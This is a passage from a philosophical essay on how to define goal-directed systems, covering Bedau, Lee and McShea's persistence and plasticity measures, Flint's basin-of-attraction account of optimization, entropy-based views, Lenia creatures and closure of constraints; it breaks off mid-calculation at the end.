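S6 requires that the causal connection between disturbance and correction not be simple and direct. A marble's displacement produces the restoring force at once, whereas a missile's correction involves a detector, a computer and fins. Bedau replies with an increasingly absurd pendulum. It hangs from a balloon by a rubber band, with a steel bob above an electromagnet, and he then suspends it from the bob of a second pendulum. The apparatus sits in a chamber without gravity. A waterfall far outside drives the generator for the electromagnet, and the number of vehicles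 on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature, which changes the length of the rubber band. The causal connections are now very indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal.

This example is less damaging to S6 than it looks. The waterfall and the traffic affect how strongly the magnet pulls and how the bob swings, but pushing the bob affects neither of them. The bob moves and the magnet pulls it back, so the path from disturbance to correction is as short as before. A fair counterexample would need a longer path, such as a camera that registers where the bob is and a motor that moves it back to the centre, but many people would say that device has a goal.

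Such a device works by negative feedback, and Tugby says that requiring negative feedback clearly excludes pendulums and marbles. But it excludes them only if feedback must include a sensor or something like one, since a marble's displacement also causes a force that reduces the displacement. Other theorists exclude the marble by considering where the energy for the correction comes from. Both approaches require examining the mechanism, which the account was meant to make unnecessary. Bedau says in a note that versions based on internal causes such as feedback face similar problems, and cites his general argument against all conditions of this kind. But his six conditions leave the feedback version largely untested.

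### Bedau's own diagnosis

Bedau concludes that a marble in a bowl has no goal because its rolling back is of no value to anyone or anything, not because the marble is too simple. By contrast, a woodpecker benefits from searching for grubs, a mammal benefits from a steady temperature, and the people who use a steam engine benefit from its governor.

Bedau supports this by giving the marble a use without changing how it moves. In one example, an animal has a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ and keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. The organ is then part of a system directed at keeping the animal upright. He reaches the same conclusion when people put a marble and bowl on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. He denies that greater size and complexity alone make the system goal-directed, since a solar system can contain a simple equilibrium system among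 its planets, rings and moons without anything in it having a goal.

Unlike the solar system, the animal also presumably senses where the marble is and shifts its weight to bring it back. The imaginary organ therefore adds both a beneficiary and a feedback controller, and either could explain why a goal appears. The two can be separated by imagining a platform that uses a marble and motors to keep itself level, still running on an island after everyone has left. Nobody benefits, yet the platform seems as directed at staying level as before. The example also does not show that the marble itself has acquired a goal, since it may only have acquired a function, as a coat peg has.

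Bedau's diagnosis depends on what it means for X to be good for Y. He says that X is good for Y if Y has interests that do not depend on how anyone else values Y, and X promotes those interests or is part of them. Water is good for a plant in this sense. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs a steady supply of water, but Bedau holds that the water is not good for it, because a whirlpool has no interests.

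He admits that explaining why plants have interests and whirlpools do not would require a theory of value. That problem is close to the original one, since anyone unsure whether a whirlpool has a goal will probably be just as unsure whether it has interests. The explanation would be circular if it said that a plant has interests because it is directed at surviving.

Bedau replies that other theories of value would avoid the circle. He also argues that the kind of good he needs is less controversial than justice or moral rightness, since botanists can discover by experiment what makes a plant healthier. That helps with plants, but it doesn't settle whether a new kind of machine or a very simple organism can be healthy at all, which are the cases people want a definition for.

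A homing missile chasing a ship is a harder case for Bedau if hitting the ship would harm everyone, including the people who fired the missile. He allows for something like this in a note, where he says that a goal-directed system need not actually be of value, as long as an appropriate person believed or intended that it would be. The missile then has a goal because its makers thought it would serve them.

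But this makes the missile's goal depend on somebody's state of mind, which the maintained-state definition was meant to avoid. It also gives a strange result for a missile that came together by accident. On Bedau's view, that missile has no goal even if it turns whenever the ship turns, because nobody intended it to be of value and it does nobody any good. Bedau can accept that result, but only people who already share his view are likely to agree.

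His diagnosis does have the clear advantage of distinguishing a fault from a new goal, which plasticity and persistence alone cannot do. If a thermostat's purpose depends on the people in the room, a slipped sensor that holds the room at 30 °C is a fault.

### Measuring how goal-directed something is

Bedau thinks the woodpecker and the marble differ in kind. Lee and McShea treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and devised separate measures of persistence and plasticity.

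To measure persistence, they count the moves that bring something closer to its goal and correct for chance. If p is the proportion of its moves that bring it closer, and R is the proportion that would do so if it moved at random, then

persistence = (p − R) / (1 − R).

The result is 1 if every move is towards the goal and 0 if the moves are no better than chance. R is a half on an open line, but walls and corners change it by limiting which moves are possible.

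Lee and McShea define plasticity as 1 divided by the rate at which a system's path to its goal lengthens as its starting distance grows. Something that always goes straight to its goal has a plasticity of 1. If each extra centimetre of starting distance adds two centimetres to the path, its plasticity is 0.5. Nagel had asked whether a system can reach its goal from different starting points. Lee and McShea measure path length instead because, on a line or a flat surface, even something moving at random will eventually reach the goal unless a barrier or a repelling force prevents it.

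Lee and McShea tried both measures on recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel where the concentration of a chemical that attracts them rose steadily from one end to the other. These bacteria swim straight, tumble into a random new direction, and swim straight again, going longer between tumbles when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea compared each bacterium's position every half second.

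Over most of the channel, persistence was only about 0.04. In one stretch, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3%) were towards the higher concentration, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Plasticity was 0.71 for one finishing line across the channel and 0.50 for another.

Lee and McShea chose the first finishing line arbitrarily, and they measured plasticity only for the bacteria that reached a line. The scores therefore show how directly the successful bacteria travelled to a place the researchers picked. The scores are not evidence that reaching that place was the bacteria's goal.

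In the second demonstration, a person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along the lines of a grid. Over 40 searches with the source in different places, the person could feel the warmth from about four grid steps away on average. Between one and two steps from the source, 89 of 136 moves (65%) brought the finger closer, compared with 38% expected by chance, so persistence was 0.44. Between four and twelve steps away, persistence ranged from 0.09 to 0.26, probably above zero because the person could see the edges of the plate and steered towards areas not yet searched. Each extra step of starting distance added nearly six steps to the path, which gives a plasticity of only 0.18.

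The person was more persistent than the bacteria but less plastic, which Lee and McShea take as a sign that goal-directedness has at least two partly separate components. The contrast is weak evidence, because they also say the two set-ups were too different for a meaningful comparison between the species. A better illustration is their thought experiment about someone who zigzags towards a goal, getting slightly closer with almost every move, and so is very persistent but takes a very long path.

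### What score would the marble get?

Tugby suggests answering the equilibrium problem by treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree, although he leaves readers to judge whether this works. The marble would have a goal, but it would be much less goal-directed than a homing missile because it returns to the bottom only from a narrow range of positions inside the bowl. He suspects Rosenblueth and Wiener would have agreed, since in 1950 they were willing to count a magnetic compass as goal-directed.

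This reply concedes Bedau's counterexample, because it accepts that the marble has a goal. It could still answer Nagel's worry that the concept would be superfluous. Everything has a temperature, and the concept of temperature is useful because temperatures differ. But the reply works only if marbles and pendulums score lower than missiles and mammals.

Lee and McShea did not test a marble, but their formulas give one released from rest on the side of a bowl a score of 1 for both persistence and plasticity, well above the person and the bacteria. They treat a run as over when the object reaches its goal. The marble rolls straight to the bottom, so every move brings it closer and its path is no longer than it has to be.

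The marble's persistence score is either perfect or undefined, depending on whether the researcher chooses beforehand to correct for the slope of the bowl. Lee and McShea say that which influences to correct for depends on what the researcher is interested in, and someone could argue that the correction for chance should remove the slope's effect because the slope forces the marble inwards. But if the slope counts as a constraint, even a marble moving "at random" could only roll inwards. R would then be 1, and the formula would divide by zero.

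This does not contradict Lee and McShea, who propose no score above which a system counts as goal-directed but leave open that someone might find one.

Tugby's suggestion relies on a different quantity, the range of disturbances a system can make up for. A small bowl scores low on this measure, but some similar systems do not. Rain that runs off the land anywhere in the Amazon's catchment, about seven million square kilometres, flows to the same river mouth and goes round most of the obstacles in its way. Bedau gives water running downhill as an example of something with no goal, yet it reaches the same place from a far wider range of starting points than any falcon could.

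## Goals as attractors

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines optimization in terms of basins of attraction. Rain that falls anywhere in the Amazon's catchment, for example, is in the basin of attraction of the river mouth. Flint was writing for researchers in agent foundations, and he began by asking what a computer program that solves an optimization problem has in common with a team of people building a house. A reader soon noticed that his answer was close to work from the 1950s that treated goal-directed behaviour as reliable convergence on a goal.

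### Flint's definition

An optimizing system, in Flint's sense, tends to move towards a set of target states from any state in a larger set, its basin of attraction. It still tends towards the same target set after something disturbs it. The target set has to be small compared with the basin. If a disturbance carries the system out of its basin, Flint says it dies.

The system includes whatever does the work as well as what it works on. For the house, Flint imagines a sealed chamber containing the builders, their food, the materials and a blueprint. If somebody takes down a wall at night, the builders rebuild it the next day. But if somebody scrambles the atoms in the chamber, no builders are left and the house doesn't get built.

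Flint did not claim that every optimizing system has a goal. He counts a tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent, and his example of a goal-directed agent is a robot that has to move a ball to a particular place. But his target set plays the role that the goal plays in the maintained-state definition, and he specifies it without mentioning minds or designers. It covers both states that a system holds, like 20 °C, and outcomes that it reaches once, like a finished house.

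His simplest worked example is a program that finds the square root of two. The program stores a guess x and adjusts it to make (x² − 2)² as small as possible. The slope is 4x(x² − 2), and at each step the program subtracts 0.001 times the slope from the guess. From a guess of 1, the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. The guesses rise until the slope is almost zero, at about 1.41421356. If someone overwrites the guess with 5 while the program is running, the next guess is 4.54 and the program still converges on the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after an interruption like that.

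Flint's program reaches the positive root only from some starting guesses, although he says any number will do. A guess of −1 leads to the negative root, and a guess of 0 stops the program at once because the slope there is zero. A guess of 16 overshoots to −0.26 and also ends at the negative root. From 30, the guesses swing back and forth and grow without limit. Every guess from just above 0 to about 15.8 leads to the positive root, so the program still meets the definition, but its basin is much smaller than Flint says.

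### Robustness, duality and retargetability

*Robustness* is one of three respects in which Flint compares optimizing systems. It is how many kinds of disturbance a system can take, and how large, without changing where it is heading. A ball in a valley still rolls to the bottom after a push, but not if someone reshapes it into a cube. A robot assigned to get the ball to the bottom will do so even if someone puts a barrier in the way. Flint concludes that there is a continuous scale from the ball alone to the ball with a capable robot.

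The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways. Changing a single bit in the robot's memory might stop it from working, while few microscopic changes would keep a ball from rolling to the bottom of a valley.

*Duality* is how clearly someone can separate the part that optimizes from the part it optimizes. The separation is easy with a robot and a vase, but according to Flint it is impossible with a tree. He imagines a single tree in a sealed cube of soil and air, 100 metres on each side. The target set contains every arrangement of the atoms in which the tree has grown as large as it can, and the basin ranges from a seed in the ground to a nearly full-grown tree. If someone moves the soil, strips the leaves or cuts the trunk at its base, the tree grows again.

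Flint rejects both natural selection and the tree's DNA as the part that does the optimizing. Natural selection explains how the seed came to exist, but not how this seed grows. DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell, and damaging it in a few cells hardly affects the tree.

*Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set without making it worse at reaching that set. Changing a few memory cells will make the robot take the vase somewhere else, and reversing one sign could make the other robot push its ball to the highest point of the valley. No microscopic change will make a ball without a robot roll to a different place. Flint puts the tree in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would take the same genetic change in all its cells at once.

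Of these, retargetability looks the most useful for telling a thermostat from a marble. A small turn of the dial gives the thermostat a new temperature to hold, while moving the marble's resting place means reshaping or tilting the bowl. Flint offers retargetability as a measure, not as a requirement for having a goal. As a requirement, it would wrongly include a pendulum whose steel bob comes to rest somewhere else when someone flips a small switch controlling a row of electromagnets, and it would nearly exclude a tree, which is hard to retarget.

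### The bottle cap

Flint contrasts his definition with an older one by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. On Flint's account, Yudkowsky took an outcome that some agent prefers and asked how likely an outcome at least as good was to arise spontaneously. The less likely this was, the more optimization must have gone into producing the outcome.

Daniel Filan objected that definitions of this sort would count a bottle cap as an optimizer. If a bottle takes up a thousandth of a room, a molecule placed at random in the room has a one in a thousand chance of being in the bottle. Two molecules have a one in a million chance of both being there, and a bottleful of water has practically no chance. The cap keeps the water in this very improbable state, but nobody thinks a bottle cap optimizes anything.

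Flint's definition excludes the cap because the water only stays where it is. The water ends up inside the bottle only if it starts there, so the basin is no larger than the target set. If someone moves a molecule outside, nothing brings it back. A rock on a beach is excluded for the same reason, since its atoms stay bound together but would not form a rock if they started apart.

One critic thought this answer relied on an arbitrary choice of basin, and asked what would happen if the basin included water anywhere in a sealed room. A bottle with an ordinary cap would still not meet the definition, because water outside the bottle does not go in. The critic then imagined a cap that lets molecules in but not out. Eventually every molecule in the room would hit the cap and end up in the bottle, so this system would meet the definition. Flint accepted a similar case, a container built to evaporate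 water from anywhere inside it and condense it in the middle, although he saw nothing like agency in it.

Filan also asked whether a person's liver optimizes for the person's income, since someone without a working liver would earn nothing. Flint replied that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, but that the question of which part does the optimizing need not have an answer. He compared it to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan said the answer to his own question was no, because a liver keeps various things in the body steady, but income is not one of them.

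Filan's answer seems better, and Flint's own method of disturbing the system supports it. If someone empties the person's bank account, the person goes back to work and the liver carries on as before. If the person's blood sugar falls, the liver releases more sugar.

### The verdict depends on the target set

Flint's example of a system that does not optimize is a billiard table with the balls in motion. If someone reaches in and moves a ball, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. He concludes that the table has no set of states that it moves towards despite disturbances.

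But there is such a set, because friction stops the balls whatever their starting positions and speeds, and they still stop if someone moves one of them. The states in which every ball is at rest therefore form a target set. This set is small. If we leave out spin and the pockets, the state of the table consists of 64 numbers, because each of the sixteen balls has two position coordinates and two velocity coordinates. In the target set, all 32 velocity coordinates are zero. A ball in a valley, which Flint accepts, differs only in that it also ends up in the same place wherever it starts.

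The satellite shows the same thing. Flint first says that a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. Later he gives it as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that he treats as a target set. His first answer is right for an orbit without air resistance, which resembles a frictionless pendulum. But a real satellite in a low orbit slowly loses speed to the thin air, and the critic who proposed the one-way cap pointed out that it heads for a different target set, as wreckage on the ground. If the satellite has thrusters that correct its orbit, the orbit is its target set again, and air resistance counts as a disturbance.

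| System | Candidate target set | Does it meet the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Billiard table | One particular arrangement of the balls | No |
| Billiard table | Every ball at rest | Yes |
| Satellite in a low orbit | Its present orbit | No |
| Satellite in a low orbit | Wreckage on the ground | Yes |
| Satellite with thrusters | Its present orbit | Yes, until the fuel runs out |
| Bottle with an ordinary cap | Water inside | No |

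Once someone has named a target set, an observer can determine whether the system moves towards it. But the definition does not specify which target sets to consider, and nearly everything that loses energy has one. Readers gave the examples of a metal bar whose temperature evens out and a galaxy whose central black hole draws in more and more of it. Flint agreed that the galaxy would qualify. Another reader thought the main difficulty is deciding which sets of states seem natural enough to count, which depends on what the observer has seen before.

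Bedau's pendulums therefore also pass. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, accepts this consequence by counting attractors as optimizers, though it treats agents as the more interesting kind. It also notes that optimization has no generally accepted formal definition.

### How small is a small target set?

Whether a target set is small depends on how we measure sets of states. Suppose someone keeps shaking a tray of 10,000 coins. Whatever the coins show at first, the number of heads soon settles between 4,800 and 5,200 and almost never leaves that range. This target set is small if we count possible numbers of heads, since it contains only 401 of the 10,001, but it includes more than 99.99% of the possible arrangements of individual coins.

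Flint needs the second way of counting to exclude the universe as a whole. The universe is moving towards a state of maximum disorder, which looks like a target set. He argues that almost every possible arrangement of matter is disordered, so the target set is nearly as large as the basin and the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system. But if someone describes the universe only by how temperature and density vary from place to place, the final state is one of a great many possible states and the target set is tiny. The same is true of the metal bar.

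Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimization by the size of the target set relative to the basin. Readers found that this number is easy to inflate. A program that only sets a stored number to zero takes 256 possible states to one if the number has 8 bits, and about 18 billion billion states to one if it has 64, though the second task is no more difficult. Someone could also make any system's basin as large as they liked by adding variables to its description that always go to zero.

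### What readers objected to

Flint said that an optimizing system is very close to a dynamical system with one or more attractors. A reviewer thought it was exactly that. If a system approaches the target set from everywhere in the basin, it also does so after any disturbance that leaves it in the basin, so the clause about disturbances adds nothing. Flint had also wondered whether dynamical systems theory covers systems that converge in some respects but not in others, such as a ball in a valley whose shape never changes. The reviewer answered that this is completely standard.

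The reviewer is right about disturbances that change the system's state once and are then over. The point also holds for lasting disturbances, such as a tilted bowl, because Flint counts everything involved as part of the system. Tilting the bowl therefore only changes the state of a larger system that includes the bowl. Flint mainly adds to the mathematics the instruction to include everything, and the three measures.

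The same reviewer complained that the definition leaves out learning. The reviewer held that an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that condition, bacteria that spread an infection and a warming climate would count as dangers of optimization alongside AI, though they call for very different remedies. Flint had already said, in reply to the black hole example, that his definition was not yet a very good definition of agency.

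This is less convincing as an objection to a definition of goals, because a thermostat holds the temperature of a room without learning anything. The part about many different worlds resembles Braithwaite's plasticity, which requires a system to reach its goal in different surroundings. A system can have some plasticity without learning, as a thermostat does when it works in both large and small rooms.

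Another critic objected that Flint's definition requires time. Suppose a program has to find the x that makes (x − 3)² smallest. It can work out that the slope is 2(x − 3), set this to zero and solve for x = 3 in one step, without improving on a first guess. This looks like optimization, but the program doesn't approach a target gradually. Flint called it a fascinating case and asked why depending on time should count against the definition. The critic answered that an optimization problem, as mathematicians normally state it, doesn't involve time.

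If someone changes the guess while Flint's program is running, later steps correct it, but if someone changes the other program's answer from 3 to 7 after it has solved the equation, the answer stays 7. Flint's definition excludes the second program because nothing in it corrects the change. Excluding it is strange for a definition of optimization but reasonable for a definition of what a system maintains.

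Some goals also have no set of states that counts as reaching them. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible, for example, will try to go faster at any speed. Readers proposed replacing the target set with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Flint agreed that a target set cannot represent such goals. But he was reluctant to replace it because someone can always invent preferences that fit what a system does, and he wanted a definition that picks out systems that "get back on track" after a disturbance.

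### Where the starting state goes

Suppose eight states of a system all lead to the same target state. Someone who sees only the target state cannot tell which of the eight the system started from. Identifying one of eight possibilities takes three yes-or-no answers, so the system has lost three bits of information about its past.

A closed system described in full detail cannot lose information in this way. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so the complete present state fixes the past as well as the future. If a system could be in any of eight states at noon, there are still eight states it could be in at one o'clock.

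This is a serious problem for Flint's definition as he words it, because he asks for a physically closed system described by the arrangement of its atoms. If every state in the basin ended up in the target set, the target set would have to be at least as large as the basin. One reader concluded that no closed physical system meets the definition, and gave the example of a mushroom growing in a sealed box of soil. Growing the mushroom releases heat, and there are far more ways to arrange the mushroom and its warmer surroundings than there were to arrange the soil and spores, even though the mushroom itself looks like a very special arrangement of atoms.

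Flint considered the related difficulty that anything in a sealed chamber eventually runs out of power and decays. He suggested assuming an outside source of power, or counting only what happens up to some time T. A time limit does not help with reversibility, since the eight states are still distinct after one second. Outside power helps only if something, such as heat, can also leave the chamber.

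*Defining optimization* adds that optimization may always be temporary. Many physical systems are ergodic, which roughly means that their path eventually spreads over the whole state space, so they cannot stay in a small target set forever.

Coarse-graining solves this problem by treating many detailed states as one, as when someone records a marble's position and speed and ignores its molecules. In this coarser description, many starting states merge into one. The information about where the marble started has gone into the motion of the molecules in the bowl and the air.

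If the surroundings absorb three bits as heat, the number of states they could be in must grow at least eightfold. At temperature T, this takes at least k_B·T·ln 8 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, this is 8.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A 5-gram marble that starts 2 cm from the centre of a bowl with a radius of 20 cm gives off about 5 × 10⁻⁵ joules before it comes to rest, which is thousands of trillions of times more. Convergence therefore requires surroundings that absorb heat or information, and a marble in a bowl meets this requirement.

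Not every coarse description is usable. Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, asks when the detailed behaviour of a system gives its coarse-grained states a well-defined behaviour of their own. Suppose a heater switches on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. Someone who records only the temperature cannot predict what happens after a reading of 20 °C, because the room might be warming or cooling, so they also have to record whether the heater is on. An observer is free to choose the variables, but whether those variables are enough to predict their own future values depends on the system's physics.

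### Redrawing the boundary of the system

The choice of boundary matters because the information has to leave whatever someone counts as the system. Samengo (2017) argues in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that this choice can create or remove a goal. She holds that a system shows goal-directed behaviour exactly when its entropy falls. Entropy here measures how many states the system might be in, so it falls when many starting states lead to a few final ones.

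Her main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature from nineteenth-century physics. A gas fills two chambers with a small door between them. The demon opens the door for molecules coming from the right and keeps it shut for molecules coming from the left, until all the gas is in the left chamber.

There are eight ways to distribute three molecules between the chambers, and the demon turns all eight into one. But the demon has to notice where each molecule started, and its memory keeps the record. If the molecules started on the left, the right and the left, the gas ends up entirely on the left and the memory reads "left, right, left". The gas and the demon together therefore have as many possible states at the end as at the start, namely eight.

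On Samengo's account, the gas has the goal of shrinking into the left chamber if the observer leaves the demon out of the system. If the observer includes the demon, the entropy stays constant and there is no goal. The molecules move the same way in both descriptions.

The demon can in principle work without using energy as long as it has blank memory left, but erasing the memory gives off heat. The one-way bottle cap would have to be such a demon. In a sealed room at a single temperature, it could not keep collecting water without filling up a memory or using energy.

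Samengo finds the same pattern in living things. A cell takes in glucose and oxygen, whose atoms are ordered, and gives out carbon dioxide, water and heat, which can take many more arrangements. She writes that plants grow because people define a plant as what grows each spring and leave out the dirt on the ground each autumn. She concludes that observers construct goal-directed agents, because seeing goals in things helps them predict events with little effort. If the demon worked only some of the time, observers who assumed that the gas has the goal of shrinking would predict badly whenever the demon stopped, and a good observer would drop or refine that assumption.

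Her link between goals and falling entropy works only for variables that someone has already picked. A hot coffee and an iced tea left in a 20 °C room both end up at 20 °C. The coffee's thermodynamic entropy falls as it cools and the tea's rises as it warms, but the range of temperatures that each drink might have shrinks in both cases. By that second measure both drinks have a goal, so her account is at least as liberal as Flint's.

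This also does not mean that observers make goals up. An observer can choose to consider the gas separately from the demon, but only an experiment can show whether the gas shrinks, and it will not shrink without a demon somewhere. Similarly, a car's speed depends on the reference point, but a measurement of that speed can still be wrong.

### Heylighen's restriction

*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) describes Francis Heylighen's 2023 proposal that a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances do not push it out of its basin of attraction. Heylighen showed that plasticity and persistence follow from this definition. He applied it only to systems far from equilibrium, which are kept going by a continuing flow of energy or matter, in order to exclude cases such as a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl, which people would not intuitively see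 as goal-directed.

The restriction separates some central cases well. A marble needs nothing to stay at the bottom of a bowl, while a mammal without food and a heated room without fuel soon cool down. But the restriction does not exclude everything Bedau wanted to exclude. A candle flame recovers its shape after a puff of air, and a whirlpool in a draining bath re-forms after someone passes a hand through it. Both depend on a steady supply of fuel or water, so both would have goals.

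Cool and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that the restriction excludes too much. They study patterns in simulated worlds where energy does not exist.

### Patterns on a grid

The best-known world of this kind is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are live. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. Every other cell is dead at the next step. Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar used this world in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) to give exact definitions of Flint's concepts of robustness and retargetability.

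In the Game of Life, one can work out part of a basin by hand. A square of four live cells on an otherwise empty grid never changes, because each cell has three live neighbours. If one of the four dies, the other three bring it back at the next step. If two die, the remaining two have only one neighbour each, so they die as well. Of the sixteen possible arrangements of live and dead cells in that square, five lead to the full square and eleven to an empty grid, all within one step. Because the rules are not reversible, states can merge without any surroundings to take up the information.

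A glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, has a much more complicated basin. According to Cool and colleagues, Randall Beer examined all 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) disturbances of the glider's surroundings and sorted them by how they affected its form and direction.

Cool and colleagues used Lenia, a smoother relative of the Game of Life. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1. At every step, a fixed rule raises or lowers that value based on a weighted average of the cells around it. Under some rules, a blob of active cells glides across the grid and keeps its shape, and researchers call such blobs creatures. The study placed blind regions in the surroundings of four creatures. Cells near a blind region average only over the neighbors outside it. The creatures started in the middle of ten different layouts, facing in each of 360 directions, and each run lasted 2,000 steps.

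Three of the four creatures tended to turn away from blind regions, although nobody had designed them to, while the fourth usually died on contact. The best survivor swung left when a region touched the range of its cells on the right, and turned more sharply the closer they got. Another often skirted along the edges. A third sometimes collapsed into a pulsing shape and set off again in the opposite direction.

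Survivors alone would be weak evidence of avoidance, since creatures that go straight into a blind region may die and not be counted. But the researchers also fixed a blind patch, three cells by three, at each active cell of each creature in turn. All four creatures turned away from the side with the patch. The patches that caused the sharpest turns were next to the ones that killed the creature or stopped it from recovering. Large turns happened only when the creature's shape became badly distorted and took a long time to recover.

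Cool and colleagues explain this by treating the creature's shape as an attractor. The rules of Lenia are the same in every direction, so a creature can have the same shape whichever way it faces. After a disturbance it returns to its shape but not necessarily to its old heading. The details of its basin of attraction determine whether it turns towards danger or away from it, and these creatures happen to turn away. They suggest that the creature's goal may be to persist as a recognisable pattern, and that steering is a by-product.

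The test for recovery compares only the values of the active cells, sorted from highest to lowest, with a typical sorted list for that creature. It ignores the cells' positions, so a creature whose cells had been shuffled into a different shape would pass. The researchers acknowledge that different shapes can have the same list, but they found that the test reliably separates intact creatures from dead, exploded and transformed ones.

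The study shows that a world without energy can contain systems that meet many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness, and it gives good evidence that the shape is what these creatures recover. It does not show that Heylighen was wrong to exclude them, since he could say that behaving this way is not enough to have a goal. Cool and colleagues would instead place the marble, the creatures and human beings on a single scale, according to how complex their attractors are, but they leave open whether anyone can build a measure of that complexity.

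Whether a Lenia creature satisfies Heylighen's restriction also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Lenia has no energy in it, but the computer that runs it uses electricity and gives off heat for as long as the creature keeps its shape. The creature therefore satisfies the restriction only if we count the computer as part of the system.

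## A system's own persistence as its goal

Cool and colleagues suggested that a Lenia creature's goal may be to persist as a recognisable pattern. Their suggestion follows an older view in biology that a living thing's basic goal is its own continued existence. On this view, a core temperature of 37 °C is a goal for a mammal only because the mammal would die without it. Ashby had already identified the variables that an animal must keep within limits to survive.

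This proposal still defines a system's goal as a state it maintains, but the state that matters is the system's own existence. This could exclude the marble in the bowl, because a marble knocked onto the floor is still a marble, whereas a person whose body stays at 20 °C dies.

### Parts that maintain one another

Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, identify an organism's goal with the conditions of its own existence, which its activity helps bring about. The heart pumps blood, which keeps the body alive, and the body in turn maintains the heart. Causes still precede their effects, because each heartbeat helps maintain the heart at later times.

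Causal loops are common in nature, so a narrower kind is defined using the idea of a constraint. A constraint affects a process but stays the same while the process runs. A slope constrains a ball that rolls down it. An enzyme constrains a chemical reaction because it speeds up the reaction without being used up.

The cylinder and piston of a steam engine are constraints too. They make the expanding steam push in one direction and do work instead of only spreading heat. The engine does not build its own cylinder, but a cell replaces its enzymes as they break down, using some of the energy that its enzymes channel. Mossio and Bich, drawing on the biologists Robert Rosen and Stuart Kauffman, call this closure of constraints. In a closed set, each constraint depends on others in the set for its existence and helps to maintain others in turn.

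A very simple cell might have two enzymes and a membrane, none of which lasts more than a day without repair. The first enzyme helps build the second, the second helps build the membrane, and the membrane holds in the ingredients from which new copies of the first enzyme form. If any one of the three stops working, all of them will be gone within a few days. The set is closed in the sense that its members maintain one another, but food still has to come in and waste has to go out.

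### Where the standard of success comes from

Closure should supply the standard of success that a marble lacks. A system with closure, Mossio and Bich write, "must behave in a specific way, otherwise it would cease to exist". A heart that pumps too weakly is failing, because the body that maintains the heart depends on the pumping. This is true even if nobody else cares whether the organism lives. Closure might even explain why a plant has interests and a whirlpool does not, which Bedau's appeal to benefit left unexplained.

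The marble clearly lacks closure. The bowl constrains its movement, but the marble's rolling neither builds nor repairs the bowl.

A thermostat also lacks closure, since it lasts about as long in a room at 15 °C as in one at 20 °C. Mossio and Bich say that artefacts have extrinsic goals, which come from a designer or user. Cybernetics defines a goal as the range within which a mechanism keeps a variable, and Mossio and Bich object that this definition does not distinguish a range that a designer chose from one that an organism needs to survive. But their own view needs a separate explanation of what makes a thermostat goal-directed, and that explanation brings back the designer's intention.

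The word "must" also raises a difficulty. An organism must behave in a certain way if it is to continue, but a similar statement holds for anything that can cease to exist. A sandcastle, for example, must stay beyond the reach of the tide. Mossio and Bich can answer that the organism does a great deal to keep itself in existence, while the sandcastle does nothing. This is a real difference in how the two persist, but it is less clear that it makes the organism's death a failure when the sandcastle's collapse is only something that happens.

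### Rivers and flames

Rain feeds rivers, rivers fill lakes, lakes evaporate into clouds, and clouds bring rain. Each stage helps produce the others, and the philosopher Georg Toepfer counts cycles of this kind as teleological. Mossio and Bich disagree, because each stage turns into the next and does not constrain it. The main constraint is the slope of the ground, which the cycle does not produce. Rivers do cut their own beds, but the water would still circulate if they didn't. On their account, the Amazon's rainwater therefore has no goal, despite its great plasticity and persistence.

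A candle flame is harder to exclude. The philosopher Mark Bickhard, whom they quote, points out that a flame keeps itself hot enough to burn, vaporises wax into fresh fuel, and sets up air currents that bring in oxygen and carry off waste. Researchers disagree about whether flames and hurricanes constrain themselves in this way or outside conditions fully determine what they do. Mossio and Bich have argued elsewhere that such systems do constrain themselves, and they accept that a flame would then have a goal, though only in a minimal sense, because it produces a single constraint and its parts have no functions.

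The account may therefore include the flame, as Heylighen's restriction did, but unlike that restriction, it gives a principled reason to exclude the water cycle.

### How much information a system needs in order to persist

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) measure the information that matters to a system, as distinct from information that is merely present. For example, a hurricane and a bird both need a steady supply of energy, but only the bird needs information about where to find it. Economists can identify the information that matters to a trader by assuming that the trader's goal is profit, but then the scientist has supplied the goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert assume only that the system persists, and ask which information it needs to do so.

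They divide the world into a system and its environment, choose a period of time, and compare two cases. In one, the system starts with the information it actually has about its environment. In the other, they scramble that information and leave everything else alone. If the system is worse at persisting in the second case, the information was helping it persist.

They apply this informally to three examples. If someone swaps rocks between fields, the rocks crumble no faster over the next year. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air will be in much the same condition an hour later. But birds that remember where they hid food will be more likely to die if someone moves them to a random part of the forest. A marble would be like the rock and the hurricane, since it rolls to the bottom of any bowl of the same shape.

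In their computer model, five locations lie in a row, and food is equally likely to be at any of them. An agent starts in the middle, knows where the food is and moves towards it. It eats as soon as it comes within one location of the food, and it dies if it goes too long without eating.

Knowing which of five equally likely places holds the food takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent can reach food in the middle three locations without moving. It needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or already within reach. These have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so the information the agent needs is

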